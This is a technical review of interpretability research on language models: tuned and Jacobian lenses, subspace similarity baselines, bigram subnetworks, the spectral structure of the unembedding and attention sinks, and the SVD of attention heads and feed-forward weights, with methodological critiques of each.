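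A = [−1 0; 0 0], so I + A = [0 0; 0 1]

The correction A has a single nonzero singular value, with input direction x, so the readout subspace for k = 1 is the coordinate that the lens discards. An SVD of the whole map I + A would give y instead.

Real corrections also move information between directions. If a layer holds a useful signal in one direction and the unembedding reads it from another, the lens has to map the first direction to the second, and the first will then appear among the top singular directions of Aₗ. A readout subspace probably mixes directions that the lens uses with directions that it suppresses, and the SVD doesn't separate them.

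The argument from low rank has a related gap. Let Aₗ⁽ᵏ⁾ be the correction matrix with only its top k singular directions kept. Lombardo and colleagues reason that if the lens gives nearly the same output with Aₗ⁽ᵏ⁾ as with Aₗ, then the projection of hₗ onto the readout subspace is enough to make the prediction. But the shortened lens still computes

hₗ + Aₗ⁽ᵏ⁾hₗ + bₗ

and the first term passes the whole hidden state through to the unembedding. A low-rank correction can go with a prediction that depends on every dimension. To test the claim, one would replace hₗ by its projection in both terms and see whether the output survives.

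The logit lens works increasingly well in the last layers, so the trained lens has less to correct there. The similarity score ignores the size of Aₗ by design and compares only directions. When a matrix is close to zero, small random differences in training can determine its leading directions. The fall in similarity in the third phase could therefore mean that the readout turns towards the unembedding, as Lombardo and colleagues believe, or that the trained lens's corrections have become too small to have stable directions.

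Training two lenses for the same layer on different text would help to tell these explanations apart. The similarity between their subspaces is the highest score one could reasonably expect between different layers. If this similarity also rises, levels off and falls with depth, the curve for different layers reflects how precisely training determines the lens.

### Similarity between unrelated subspaces

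The score's chance level, or floor, rises with k. *Principal angles between random subspaces and polynomials in two free projections* (2021) derives how the principal angles of two random subspaces are distributed when the number of dimensions is large. The mean cosine follows by integration. With α = k/d, for α up to one half,

floor = (sin θ − θ cos θ) / (πα), where cos θ = 1 − 2α

At α = 1/2 the angles are spread evenly between 0 and 90 degrees, and the formula reduces to 2/π, the average cosine over that range. For the values of k in the study it gives:

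| k as a share of d | 1% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 25% | 35% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score of two random subspaces | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.64 |

One can correct a score for chance by subtracting the floor and dividing by 1 minus the floor. This changes a score of 0.7 to 0.63 at k = 5% and to 0.17 at k = 50%.

The floor is the same at every layer, so it can't produce the rise and fall. But it partly explains the loss of contrast that Lombardo and colleagues see at large k, where even unrelated layers must score well.

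Random subspaces are also too weak a baseline for comparing neighbouring layers. The state after one layer is the state before it plus an update, so when the update is relatively small, a lens trained for one layer will work nearly as well for the next. Csordás and colleagues found that the relative size of updates in Llama 3.1 70B drops near the middle and recovers at the end. If the same happens in Qwen2.5 and OLMo2, a score curve that is high in the middle and falls at the end could just reflect update size. A fairer baseline would add random updates of the same relative size to the hidden states, train new lenses and recompute the scores.

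### Whether there are three phases

The breakpoint method takes one point from each half of the network, so it returns three phases for any curve. It also guarantees that the first breakpoint falls in the first half and the second in the second half, which Lombardo and colleagues count as confirmation.

The method can produce similar percentages from a curve with no phases. Let x be depth from 0 to 1, and let the similarity follow the parabola 1 − (2x − 1)², which bends equally everywhere. In the first half, the line between the endpoints has slope 2, and the parabola is farthest from it where its own slope is also 2, at x = 1/4. By symmetry, the second breakpoint is at x = 3/4, so the method would report phases of 25%, 50% and 25%. The measured averages of 20%, 59% and 21% differ from these by less than their spread across models. A curve with a slightly flatter top, 1 − (2x − 1)⁴, gives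 about 19%, 63% and 19%.

Lombardo and colleagues checked the overall shape of the similarity scores by fitting four families of curves to them. The fits explained at least 90% of the variance for most models, and never less than 75%. The two families that always have a single peak fit at least as well as the two that can also take other shapes. This supports a single rise and fall, but not sharp transitions, because a smooth bell curve also has a single peak. None of the four families can produce two peaks, so the comparison would probably have missed a second one.

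The checks across k are more convincing. With k at 1%, 3%, 25%, 35% and 50% of d, the breakpoints stayed close to those from the middle range, with a standard deviation of at most 3.9% of depth, compared with about 14% for breakpoints placed at random within each half. The location of the breakpoints therefore doesn't depend on one convenient choice of k. The eight values of k are not independent tests, however, since they all use the same lenses and each larger subspace contains the smaller ones.

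The way the phases scale with depth is the best evidence that the curve is more than a featureless arch. If a deeper model just stretched the same parabola, each extra layer would add 0.25 layers to the first phase, 0.5 to the second and 0.25 to the third. In Qwen2.5 the first and third phases grow much more slowly. In OLMo2 the first phase grows by 0.26 layers per extra layer, almost exactly as stretching would predict, and only the third is clearly slower. Each family has only a few models, so a straight line fits them easily. In both families the last phase takes a nearly fixed number of layers, and this finding seems the most likely to hold up.

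The measurements of the updates don't depend on the breakpoint method, but they are weaker evidence about candidates than their names suggest. Two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.012, so the small cosines between update and state that Lombardo and colleagues take as a sign of superposition would be expected anyway.

Taking absolute values also hides a change of sign. If updates turn from partly opposing the state to partly reinforcing it, as they do in Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine has to pass through zero. This crossing could explain the low point of the absolute cosine in the second phase without a special mechanism for overriding candidates. Lombardo and colleagues call their evidence correlational and suggest activation patching as the next step. They did not test whether removing a readout subspace changes the model's prediction.

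### What a lens can read from the current word

The early hit rate has a simpler possible explanation than a set of candidates in superposition. As with the common tokens that Gupta and colleagues found in the first layers, the lens may have learned little more than which tokens usually follow the current one. Bigram models predict each token from the one before it in this way, and a few hundred million tokens of training text are enough to learn the common pairs.

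A lens that always predicted the same token would score much lower, since the ten most common tokens together make up only a third of the final predictions in Pythia-6.9B. A hit rate of 20–33% therefore suggests that the lens uses at least the current token, but it doesn't show that the lens uses anything earlier in the text.

Comparing the lens with an actual bigram model would show how much of the early hit rate comes from bigram statistics. Another test would compare the lens's top tokens at positions with the same current token but different preceding text. If the top tokens are the same at all of them, the lens gets no more information from the first layer than a bigram table would provide.

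The lens could have learned this table by itself. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, provide separate evidence that the model contains one. They looked for a small subset of a model's weights that predicts like a bigram model when all the others are set to zero, apart from the embeddings, unembedding and normalisation, which they always kept. They froze the weights and multiplied each one by a trainable number between 0 and 1. They trained these numbers to make the model match bigram probabilities, with a penalty on the total amount of weight kept, and gradually pushed each number towards exactly 0 or 1.

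They found such subsets in all the Pythia and GPT-2 models they tried, up to about a billion parameters. They measured success by correlating the subnetwork's surprisal (the negative log-probability) for each next token with a bigram model's. The correlation levels off at about 10 million weights whatever the size of the model. In Pythia 1B, 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings reach a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.63 for the full model. More of these weights lie in the first feed-forward layer than in any other part of the network.

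Searching for weights is a form of training and has the same weakness as a lens. Chang and Bergen found bigram subnetworks even in untrained models, especially after inserting the embeddings and unembedding of a trained one, although the correlations were lower. Selecting from a billion random weights can evidently produce part of the bigram table. A subset that reproduces bigram predictions is therefore weak evidence that the model uses those weights to make them.

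Deletion experiments provide stronger evidence. Deleting the bigram subnetwork from the trained model made it generate text that repeated a single frequent token, and damaged its predictions about as much as deleting a slightly larger subset of weights chosen to preserve the model's full output. Deleting a random subset with the same size and distribution across the parts of the network as the bigram subnetwork had almost no effect. This shows that the chosen weights matter, but they may do more than predict bigrams. Lad and colleagues had already found that models break down without their first layer, where many of these weights are.

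Chang and Bergen also measured how much the hidden states at each layer are rotated relative to the input embeddings and the final states. For each layer, they fitted one linear map from the hidden states back to the current token's input embedding and another forward to the final state, then took the median angle of each map's eigenvalues. A random matrix would give about 90 degrees. In GPT-2 large, the first layer increases the rotation to the input embedding from 0 to 56 degrees and reduces the rotation to the final state from 71 to 46. In Pythia 160M, the bigram subnetwork alone reproduces this shift, with the rotation to the final state falling from 69 to 35 degrees. Random subnetworks of the same size show a much smaller shift.

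The first layer thus moves the state from the current token towards the next one, and the fitted maps alone can't explain why a trained subset of weights does this and a random subset doesn't. This gives guess-then-refine some support that doesn't depend on a tuned lens. The shift is only partial, which may be why the logit lens still recovers almost nothing at this depth in Qwen2.5 and OLMo2. "Seeding" may overstate what the first layer does, since it mostly looks up what usually follows the current token.

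### Directions defined by their effect on later output

A tuned lens learns which features of a state correlate with the final prediction. Another approach is to ask what the model would do if the state changed. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) use this approach to define a set of states they call the J-space. They worked at Anthropic and mostly studied its model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

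Their starting point is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that gives the change in every coordinate of a final state for a small change in each coordinate of an earlier one. They averaged it over a thousand short texts, over all positions t, and over all positions t′ from t onwards:

Jₗ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,t ]

The Jacobian lens multiplies a hidden state by Jₗ and then applies the usual normalisation and unembedding W. It is not fitted to the model's answers. Each row of WJₗ is a direction in hidden-state space that corresponds to one vocabulary token. Moving the state in that direction makes the token more likely, on average, at the current position or later. Gurnee and colleagues call a concept with such a direction verbalizable, because the model can put it into words.

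The J-space is a union of cones, not a subspace. Each cone contains the combinations of a few token directions, usually at most 25, with no negative coefficients. Gurnee and colleagues impose these limits because there are more vocabulary tokens than dimensions, so unrestricted combinations could reach almost any state. The sum of two states in the J-space can fall outside it, because the sum may need up to 50 tokens. Principal angles don't apply either, since they are defined between subspaces. Instead of projecting a state, Gurnee and colleagues search for the nearest point in the J-space.

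This search could exaggerate how well the method fits, because the best 25 of so many directions will fit part of any vector. Gurnee and colleagues compared the fit with that of the same number of random directions. The J-space accounted for at most 10% of the hidden states' variance beyond this baseline.

This part is small but has a large effect on some tasks. One prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the Jacobian lens ranks it highly in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the state and left everything perpendicular to both unchanged. The answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, these swaps produced the answer that matched the swapped-in concept in 70% of cases in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

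The output defines these directions, so they can be expected to influence it, but the definition doesn't guarantee that adding "ant" will produce "6". To rule out that the "spider" direction already contained some "8", the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the animals took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth.

A further test used directions that didn't come from the Jacobian lens. The direction for each unspoken intermediate concept was the average hidden state over several prompts that implied it, minus the average over all the concepts. Each direction was split into its J-space part, with 10–15% of the variance, and the remainder. Exchanging only the J-space parts changed the answer as expected in 61% of 90 prompts. Exchanging the much larger remainders did so in 28%, and this fell to 6% when the J-space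 part of the concept was held at its original value. Most of the remainder's effect had apparently passed through the J-space at later layers.

The J-space seems to carry intermediate results that the model needs for inference, while much routine prediction takes place elsewhere. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model processed a question about a Spanish passage, the model named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it. Asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Removing the ten most active token directions at each position, except those of likely next tokens, brought accuracy on two-step questions close to zero when done over the widest range of layers. The removal changed most next-token predictions in ordinary text much less.

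When Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one country, month, animal or number for another across 16 kinds of question, only 76 of 192 attempts gave the answer that matched the replacement, and number words did poorly. The lens also has a direction only for concepts that correspond to a single token, so a concept such as "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words, if at all.

Gurnee and colleagues trained a tuned lens on the same model and compared it with the Jacobian lens and the logit lens. The tuned lens was the best at predicting the final output from any layer, and the Jacobian lens was the worst through most of the network. For finding intermediate concepts, the Jacobian lens was the best and the tuned lens the worst. On a question whose intermediate step was Mars and whose answer was "red", the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the depth onwards, while the Jacobian lens showed "color",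 then "Mars", then "red". On two-step questions, deleting the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as deleting the corresponding direction of either other lens.

The hit rate could therefore rise in the middle layers because the lens predicts the answer from clues before the model has computed it. Lombardo and colleagues interpret the rise as one candidate gaining on the others, but this competition may occur only in the lens's predictions.

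In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's matrix was almost the identity. After Gurnee and colleagues removed the constant vector bₗ, the lens's output nearly matched the logit lens's. The correction matrix must have been small at these depths, so its singular directions would have described very little. The lenses for Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 can't work the same way, because a constant vector alone could hardly reach a hit rate of 20%. The difference may come from the models or from how long each group trained its lenses. Anyone interpreting the singular directions of a correction matrix should first check its size relative to the identity at each layer.

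## The singular directions of the output matrix

The directions that a trained lens uses depend partly on its training. The model's own output matrix, the unembedding W, is a readout that needs no further training. Its singular value decomposition ranks the directions of the final hidden state by how far they move the logits, so it seems a natural measure of how much each direction matters to the prediction. This measure is least reliable for the lowest-ranked few per cent of directions, which matter more than their rank suggests.

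### How the output matrix ranks directions

Written as a sum, the decomposition is

W = Σᵢ σᵢaᵢvᵢᵀ, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0

Each vᵢ is a direction of the hidden state, and each aᵢ is a list of numbers, one per vocabulary token, whose squares sum to one. Moving the normalised final state by ε along vᵢ changes the logits by εσᵢaᵢ, which has length εσᵢ. Only the softmax comes after this step, so no later layer can undo the change.

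Analysts usually adjust W before they decompose it. They multiply in the learned factors of the final normalisation, and some also subtract from each column its average over the vocabulary, since only differences between logits matter. After this centring,

σᵢ² = Σₜ (wₜ · vᵢ)²

where wₜ is the row of W for token t. The squared singular value measures how widely the rows spread along vᵢ, and it counts every token equally, however rare. A direction can therefore rank last because the vocabulary as a whole hardly varies along it, and still separate the two tokens that are plausible at some point in a text.

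### The weakest directions and attention sinks

Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, introduced filters that remove parts of a hidden state according to this ranking. The filters divide the singular directions of a LLaMA-2 model's unembedding into 20 equal bands. Cancedda called the last band dark because its contents barely affect the logit lens's output, and first guessed that models keep information about the whole text there, where it can't disturb the next-token prediction. The experiments suggested that models use the band for attention sinks instead.

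An attention head assigns a weight to each position it can attend to, and a softmax forces these weights to sum to one. The weight therefore has to go somewhere even when no position holds relevant information. In that case, language models learn to put it on the first position, called the attention sink, which usually holds a marker for the beginning of the text. Since a head copies information from wherever it attends, the sink works best if its content has little effect on the prediction.

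In LLaMA-2 13B, the feed-forward part of layer 3 (counting from zero) adds a very long vector to the first token's state, almost entirely within the dark band. The vector stays until the last few layers erase it. When a filter removed the dark band from that feed-forward output, the loss (the average negative log-probability of the correct next token) stayed high no matter how many other bands the filter let through.

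In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trace this model's massive activations to the same feed-forward block, and find that blocks near the end cancel them by adding the opposite values. They also report that arranging the normalisation differently can suppress massive activations while keeping the sinks, so a sink doesn't require such extreme values.

To find out which positions needed a band, Cancedda also tried exchanging the filtered components between texts, at the same position and layer, instead of removing them from every position. The first token's state is identical in all texts because no earlier token can influence it, so the exchange scrambled every position except the first, which is the attention sink. Including the dark band in the exchange no longer caused a jump in the loss, but removing it from the first token alone did. Cancedda concluded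 that the band's main function is to support attention sinks.

A filter could remove many other directions as long as it kept the dark band. Suppressing the five bands just above it, a quarter of all directions, after layer 12 of the 13B model raised the loss from 2.47 to 2.74. That increase is small compared with the effect of losing the sink, but it raises the perplexity (the exponential of the loss) from 11.8 to 15.5, so those bands do contribute to the model's predictions.

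A few later tokens also attract attention from many positions. From about layer 13, their states had an unusually large dark component but pointed in directions almost unrelated to the first token's state. Cancedda left open whether these tokens were additional sinks. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reports weaker sinks of this kind in 11 model families. Feed-forward blocks in the middle layers create them by moving a token's state towards the main sink's direction. The two studies disagree about the direction of these states, perhaps because they selected different tokens.

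### Confidence through the normalisation

The weakest directions have a second use in the last layer. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied entropy neurons, which have large output weights but change all the logits by nearly the same amount. Training penalises large weights, so a neuron that keeps them probably does something useful. In GPT-2 Small, the singular values of the unembedding drop to almost zero around the 755th of 768 directions, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively into the remaining dozen or so.

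These directions can affect the output by changing the divisor in the normalisation, as the large first coordinate did in the earlier three-coordinate example. If a neuron adds a vector that the unembedding maps to zero, and this vector is at right angles to the final state and has three times its squared length, the divisor doubles. Every logit difference then halves, so odds of 9 to 1 between two tokens become 3 to 1.

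Stolfo and colleagues tested this mechanism by fixing a neuron's activation at its average, once with the divisor allowed to change and once with it held at its original value. Holding the divisor fixed made little difference to the effect on the loss for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons. About 80% of the effect passes through the divisor in GPT-2, LLaMA-2 7B and Phi-2, but only about 40% does in Pythia and Gemma, where the direct effect on the logits must be more important.

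When a passage occurs a second time, GPT-2 Small predicts its continuation with great confidence. Keeping one entropy neuron's activation from rising above its average during the repetition reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%, so the neuron normally lowers the model's confidence there. On ordinary text, the same neuron slightly worsens correct predictions but limits the loss when the model is confidently wrong.

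Confidence can also change without the normalisation. Stolfo and colleagues found token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. One such neuron in Pythia 410M lowers the logits of common tokens. Yet this brings the output closer to the overall token frequencies, apparently because the model would otherwise predict common tokens too often.

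### Two measures of a change in the logits

If the weakest directions mattered only through the normalisation, the ranking would still be accurate for their direct effect. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) examined this effect by holding the normalisation divisor fixed and comparing two measures of each change.

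Let δℓ be the change in the logits, minus its average over the V tokens of the vocabulary. The logit distance is the squared length of this change:

D = ‖δℓ‖²

The Fisher term is half its variance, with each token weighted by its probability pₜ:

F = ½ Σₜ pₜ(δℓₜ − m)², where m = Σₜ pₜδℓₜ

For small changes, F approximates K, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new distributions, which Xu calls the prediction change. Both D and F are sums over pairs of tokens:

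D = (1/V) Σ (δℓₜ − δℓₛ)²

2F = Σ pₜpₛ(δℓₜ − δℓₛ)²

The logit distance weights all token pairs equally, although nearly all of them include a token with almost no chance of coming next. The Fisher term puts almost all its weight on pairs in which both tokens are plausible.

Suppose a sentence is about pouring milk into something, and the model gives "cup" and "glass" a probability of one half each. Raising the logit of "cup" by ε and lowering that of "glass" by ε gives D = 2ε². The weighted average change m is zero, so F = ½(½ε² + ½ε²) = ε²/2. The same changes to two very improbable tokens also give D = 2ε², but F is close to zero. Raising both "cup" and "glass" by ε gives almost the same D, but F = 0 because their probabilities stay at one half each.

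For a change along a single singular direction, δℓ = εσᵢaᵢ, and the ratio of the two measures is

F/D = ½ Varₚ(aᵢ)

where the variance again weights each token by its probability. The singular value cancels. Whether a direction has a large effect per unit of logit distance depends only on how much the probable tokens differ in aᵢ. To compare whole bands, Xu computes F/D for each of the 20 bands and divides it by the same ratio for random subspaces. The resulting curve is the consequence spectrum, and a value of one means that a band affects the prediction as much per unit of logit distance as random directions do.

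### Changes of equal length

Xu tested ten models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B, and two Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters. Xu ran each model on the first 128 tokens of each of 1,024 web documents, then took the final hidden state at the last token and replaced its component in one band with the average of that component over 512 other documents. This removes whatever was specific to the document in that band.

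The control was the same replacement in eight random subspaces of the same dimension, with each random change rescaled to the length of the band's change in that document. Without rescaling, the band could have a larger effect only because the states have larger components there. In eight of the ten models, the bottom band's change had 2.8 to 5.6 times the squared length of the random changes before rescaling.

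Changes in the bottom band moved the logits much less than random changes of the same length, with 0.09 to 0.29 times the squared distance. But in every model, they changed the prediction and increased the loss several times more on average (the prediction change was 3.5 times larger in Qwen3-8B, for example). The consequence spectrum stayed within about a factor of two of random for most bands, then rose steeply over the last few.

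These averages conceal large differences between documents. The table gives the range over the ten models.

| Bottom band compared with random changes of equal length | Range |
|---|---|
| Documents with a larger effect per unit of logit distance | 83–93% |
| Documents with a larger total prediction change | 47–68% |
| Documents whose top token changes | 25–48%, against 10–29% for random changes |
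| Median extra loss per document | −0.13 to 0.02 nats |
| Share of all extra loss in the most affected tenth of documents | 63–115% |

(A nat is the unit of loss under natural logarithms. The last share can exceed 100% because the deletion may raise the total loss of the remaining documents less than random changes do.) In a typical document, deleting the bottom-band component raises the loss about as much as a random change of the same length, and a minority of documents accounts for most of the average difference. The large effect per unit of logit distance holds across many more documents.

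The equal-length result also held in 55 of 56 further combinations of model, kind of text and position, including computer code and two instruction-tuned models. In the main test, the prediction change and the extra loss remained larger than for random changes when the divisor could change, so the direct effect exists alongside the one Stolfo and colleagues described. The result does not hold for every subspace in which the states vary a lot. A subspace of the same size along the leading principal components of the states had an F/D of 0.4 to 2.5 times the random value, compared with 12 to 38 times for the bottom band.

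The top of the singular-value ranking is more reliable than the bottom. Deleting the top band raised the loss by 0.60 to 1.75 nats, at least as much as deleting the bottom band in nine of the ten models. "Dark" is too strong a word for the bottom band in these models, because its average squared singular value is 31–41% of the average over all directions and there is no gap in the singular values at its upper edge. GPT-2 Small is a more extreme case, with a dozen directions that have almost no effect on the output.

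### Why likely tokens differ along weak directions

Xu attributes the result to the leading pair, the two most probable tokens in each document. Xu takes the difference between the two tokens' unembedding vectors and measures the share of its squared length that lies in a given band of singular directions. The share expected by chance is 5%. In the bottom band, the leading pair's share was several times higher than chance. The share for two tokens drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary was below 5%, as the band's small singular values require.

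Most of the leading pair's high share comes from token frequency. Pairs drawn in proportion to the tokens' average predicted probability had 7 to 11 times the share of pairs drawn uniformly. The leading pair's share was only 1.3 to 1.6 times that of the probability-weighted pairs, and this remaining factor is the part specific to the text.

Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, give separate evidence that the weakest directions matter for common tokens. For three models, they built a hidden state whose logits match overall token frequencies as closely as possible, then removed one singular direction of the unembedding at a time. The logits of the 100 most common tokens changed most when the removed direction was at either end of the ranking. The singular values cancel in this calculation too, so the small singular values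 of the weakest directions can't produce the effect. Most tokens in a vocabulary are rare, and these dominate the sum that gives σᵢ², so a direction that mainly distinguishes common tokens could easily have a small singular value.

Two further results fit Xu's explanation. Xu sorted the documents into ten groups by the leading pair's share and found extra loss only in groups whose average share was above 5%. Flattening the distribution should also remove the effect, because the Fisher term then gives more weight to unlikely tokens. At a softmax temperature of 8 (dividing all logits by 8), the bottom band's prediction change fell to between 0.09 and 0.30 times that of random changes, almost exactly the ratio of their logit distances.

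The bottom band seems to help separate likely tokens in general, including the top two, rather than only choosing between those two. Of the prediction change beyond that caused by random changes, 27–51% was probability moving within the leading pair, and 44–64% was probability moving between the pair and all other tokens. In eight of the ten models, when a change in the bottom band replaced the top token, the previous runner-up took its place less often than under random changes.

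Xu tested the choice within the pair more directly by replacing a document's bottom-band component with that of a donor document whose top token was the first document's runner-up. In nine of the ten models, the median replacement closed 15–54% of the gap between the two documents' log-odds for the pair, beyond the effect of random replacements of the same length. In the tenth, Qwen3-8B, the interval included zero. The transfer was no larger than expected from the pair's share in the band, so there is no sign of a special mechanism for choosing between candidates. Donors picked at random had no such effect, which is expected because they give the other document's candidates almost no probability.

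### Truncation by singular value

Compression is a practical test of the ranking. A common way to shrink a matrix is to delete the directions with the smallest singular values, which minimises the squared error in the matrix. Xu truncated the unembedding this way without retraining, and replaced the deleted component of the hidden state with its average.

In all ten models, deleting the 5, 10 or 20% of directions with the smallest singular values raised the loss more than deleting a random subspace of the same size, although it changed the logits less in almost every case. At 20%, the difference in loss was 0.11 to 1.24 nats. The comparisons match the number of deleted directions but not the size of the change to the states, so part of the increase in loss comes from the states' large components along the directions with the smallest singular values.

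Xu then used the 512 calibration documents to estimate the Fisher term for deleting each singular direction, and ranked the same directions by that estimate. Deleting the lowest-ranked 10% or 20% raised the loss less than random truncation did in every model. At 20%, this ranking and the earlier one agreed on at most 27% of the directions to delete.

A third method, whitened truncation, minimises the average logit distance on actual hidden states, and in most models it raised the loss even less than ranking by Fisher term did. It can delete any subspace, not only a set of singular directions, and it accounts for how much the states vary along each direction, which the singular values do not reflect. Logit distance can therefore still be a workable guide to what to delete when measured on real states, and the main mistake is to infer importance from the weights alone.

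### The same band at different depths

Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, dispute that attention sinks are the bottom band's main function inside the network. They studied Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and left the first token untouched throughout. In one experiment, the models read 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 again, which they normally copy almost perfectly. Swapping the bottom-band components between such sequences in four consecutive layers reduced Qwen's copying accuracy nearly to zero when the first of those layers was anywhere from 4 to 20. A control swap in the middle of the spectrum, chosen to do equal damage on ordinary text, left copying largely intact. The effect was smaller in Llama but still larger than that of the control swap.

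They also gave the models passages that contradict a well-known fact and measured how often the passage's answer was more probable than the usual one. In Qwen, shuffling the bottom-band components between positions in layers 20–23 lowered this share from 88% to 22%, compared with 81% under the control. In Llama, it lowered the share from 83% to 65%, compared with 87% under the control. Performance on factual questions without a passage hardly dropped in either model.

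Cancedda's exchange experiment could have missed this function because it measured the average loss on prompts of about 33 tokens, where copying from much earlier in the text rarely helps. Kuleshova and colleagues also found that disturbing the band had little effect on the loss for ordinary text in most layers. The studies also used different models. In the newer experiments, the control matches the band in damage to ordinary text but not in the length of the change, so some of the difference between them could reflect larger changes to the state.

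The same few per cent of directions thus support a sink at the first token, seem to carry information for copying at later tokens in the middle layers, and hold part of the difference between likely tokens in the final state. The model's last step defines these directions, but earlier layers can use them for something else. An analyst who labelled the bottom band from layer 12 alone, as "sink directions", or from the final state alone would misread its role in the other. A claim about stages therefore has to specify the token position as well as the subspace and the layers.

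In residual sharpening, a late update in the bottom band of singular directions can lower confidence by increasing the state's norm, and so the normalization divisor, or it can reorder the candidates directly. Holding the divisor fixed during a test misses the first effect, while recomputing it mixes the two, so both tests are needed.

The proposed test with a candidate subspace also needs a stricter control. Ten tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary would be mostly rare ones, and the differences between rare tokens lie outside the bottom band, whereas likely tokens differ within it regardless of the text. Drawing the control tokens in proportion to their average predicted probability would remove most of this mismatch.

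Xu studied only the final hidden state, in models of up to 8 billion parameters and at most 128 tokens into a text. A change of the right length may also produce a state that never occurs naturally. It remains untested whether logit distance and effect on the prediction diverge in the same way at earlier layers, where a change passes through further layers that can amplify or cancel it. One could test this by repeating the equal-length comparison in a middle layer, leaving the first token unchanged, and measuring how much the prediction changes after the remaining layers have run.

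## The singular directions of weights inside the network

Most of what a layer writes to the residual stream matters because later layers read it, but the unembedding's singular directions don't show which directions those layers use. The weights of the attention heads and feed-forward blocks show this more directly, because their singular value decomposition ranks the directions that each component reads from the stream and writes back to it.

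### Decomposing heads and feed-forward parts

An attention head has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, determine how strongly the head attends to each position, and the value and output matrices, W_V and W_O, determine what it copies from there. Each pair acts only as a product, so analysts decompose the products. Let x be the state at the position that attends and y the state at a position it can attend to. Before the softmax, and up to a constant factor, the attention score is

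xᵀΩy = Σₖ σₖ(x · uₖ)(vₖ · y), with Ω = W_QᵀW_K

Both uₖ and vₖ are directions that the head reads, one at each position. A term is large only if x has a large component along uₖ and y has one along the matching vₖ. The output-value product W_OW_V instead has input directions that the head reads and output directions that it writes. In GPT-2 small, each head works in 64 dimensions and the residual stream has 768, so each product has at most 64 nonzero singular values.

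The two feed-forward matrices need separate decompositions because a nonlinear function is applied between them. The input directions of the first matrix and the output directions of the second lie in the residual stream, and each of these directions combines many neurons.

Analysts interpret these directions by using the unembedding to score tokens, as Geva and colleagues did with value vectors. Representational drift can make the results misleading, as it can with the logit lens. Analysts list both the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring tokens for each direction because its sign is arbitrary: reversing both directions of a pair leaves the matrix unchanged.

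It is easy to confuse a head's input directions with its output directions. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) applies the method to a few heads in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B that support factual answers. It writes the product as W_OW_V = USV and interprets the rows of V. These rows are the directions the head responds to if hidden states are columns, but if the software stores states as rows, the product reverses and the rows of V are the directions the head writes.

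Singular directions are also unstable when their singular values are close. If two values are equal, rotating the two pairs of directions together leaves the matrix unchanged. If they are nearly equal, a tiny change in the weights can mix the directions, and both word lists may change completely.

### Lists of related words

In 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black made the first broad claim that these word lists are meaningful. In GPT-2 medium, the leading directions of one late head's output-value product gave words about writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. Millidge and Black reported similar lists for feed-forward matrices but had little success with query-key products.

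They labelled 960 feed-forward directions by hand, counting a direction as interpretable if roughly 70–80% of its top tokens shared a meaning. The share of interpretable directions rose with depth. GPT-3 then labelled the top 30 directions of each feed-forward matrix in three sizes of GPT-2 and found a meaning in about 70–80% of them. In the hand labels, lower-ranked directions were less often interpretable, but the share in which GPT-3 found a meaning hardly changed with rank. GPT-3 also tended to assign themes to token lists that had none, and a second prompt meant to catch this only partly worked.

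As a control, Millidge and Black decomposed random Gaussian matrices and saw no themes, so the procedure doesn't produce themed lists from just any matrix. But their impression can't replace a count of the themes that the same labeller finds in random matrices, especially since that labeller invents themes. Geva and colleagues' annotators did find some patterns in random vectors.

Neither a Gaussian matrix nor a trained matrix with its entries shuffled keeps to the directions that real weights favour. If a head writes only into a region associated with words for places, random mixtures of its 64 output directions would also produce lists of places, so the theme would be a property of the head rather than of its singular directions. Labelling these mixtures and the singular directions without knowing which is which would show whether the decomposition adds anything.

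Even a difference there would be weak evidence about processing. Latent semantic analysis, an old technique for searching documents, gets themed lists from the SVD of a table of word counts, and such a table performs no computation. Millidge and Black also tested directions by removing them. On a prompt that called for "fire", removing one head's fire direction lowered the log-probability of "fire" more than removing the head's other directions, and removing an ice direction raised it. Removing a single direction rarely changed the model's overall behavior.

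Random matrices also provide a null baseline for the singular values. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) compares weights from BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B with the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the singular values of a large matrix with independent random entries. For a feed-forward matrix with four times as many neurons as dimensions, the law predicts that the largest singular value before training is three times the smallest. After training, some types of matrix still follow the law, while others depart from it strongly at both the smallest and largest singular values. *Small Singular Values Matter* reports that the singular directions overlap considerably with the principal components of the activations where the singular values depart from the law. A direction whose singular value still fits the law deserves more suspicion, although the law doesn't describe where directions point.

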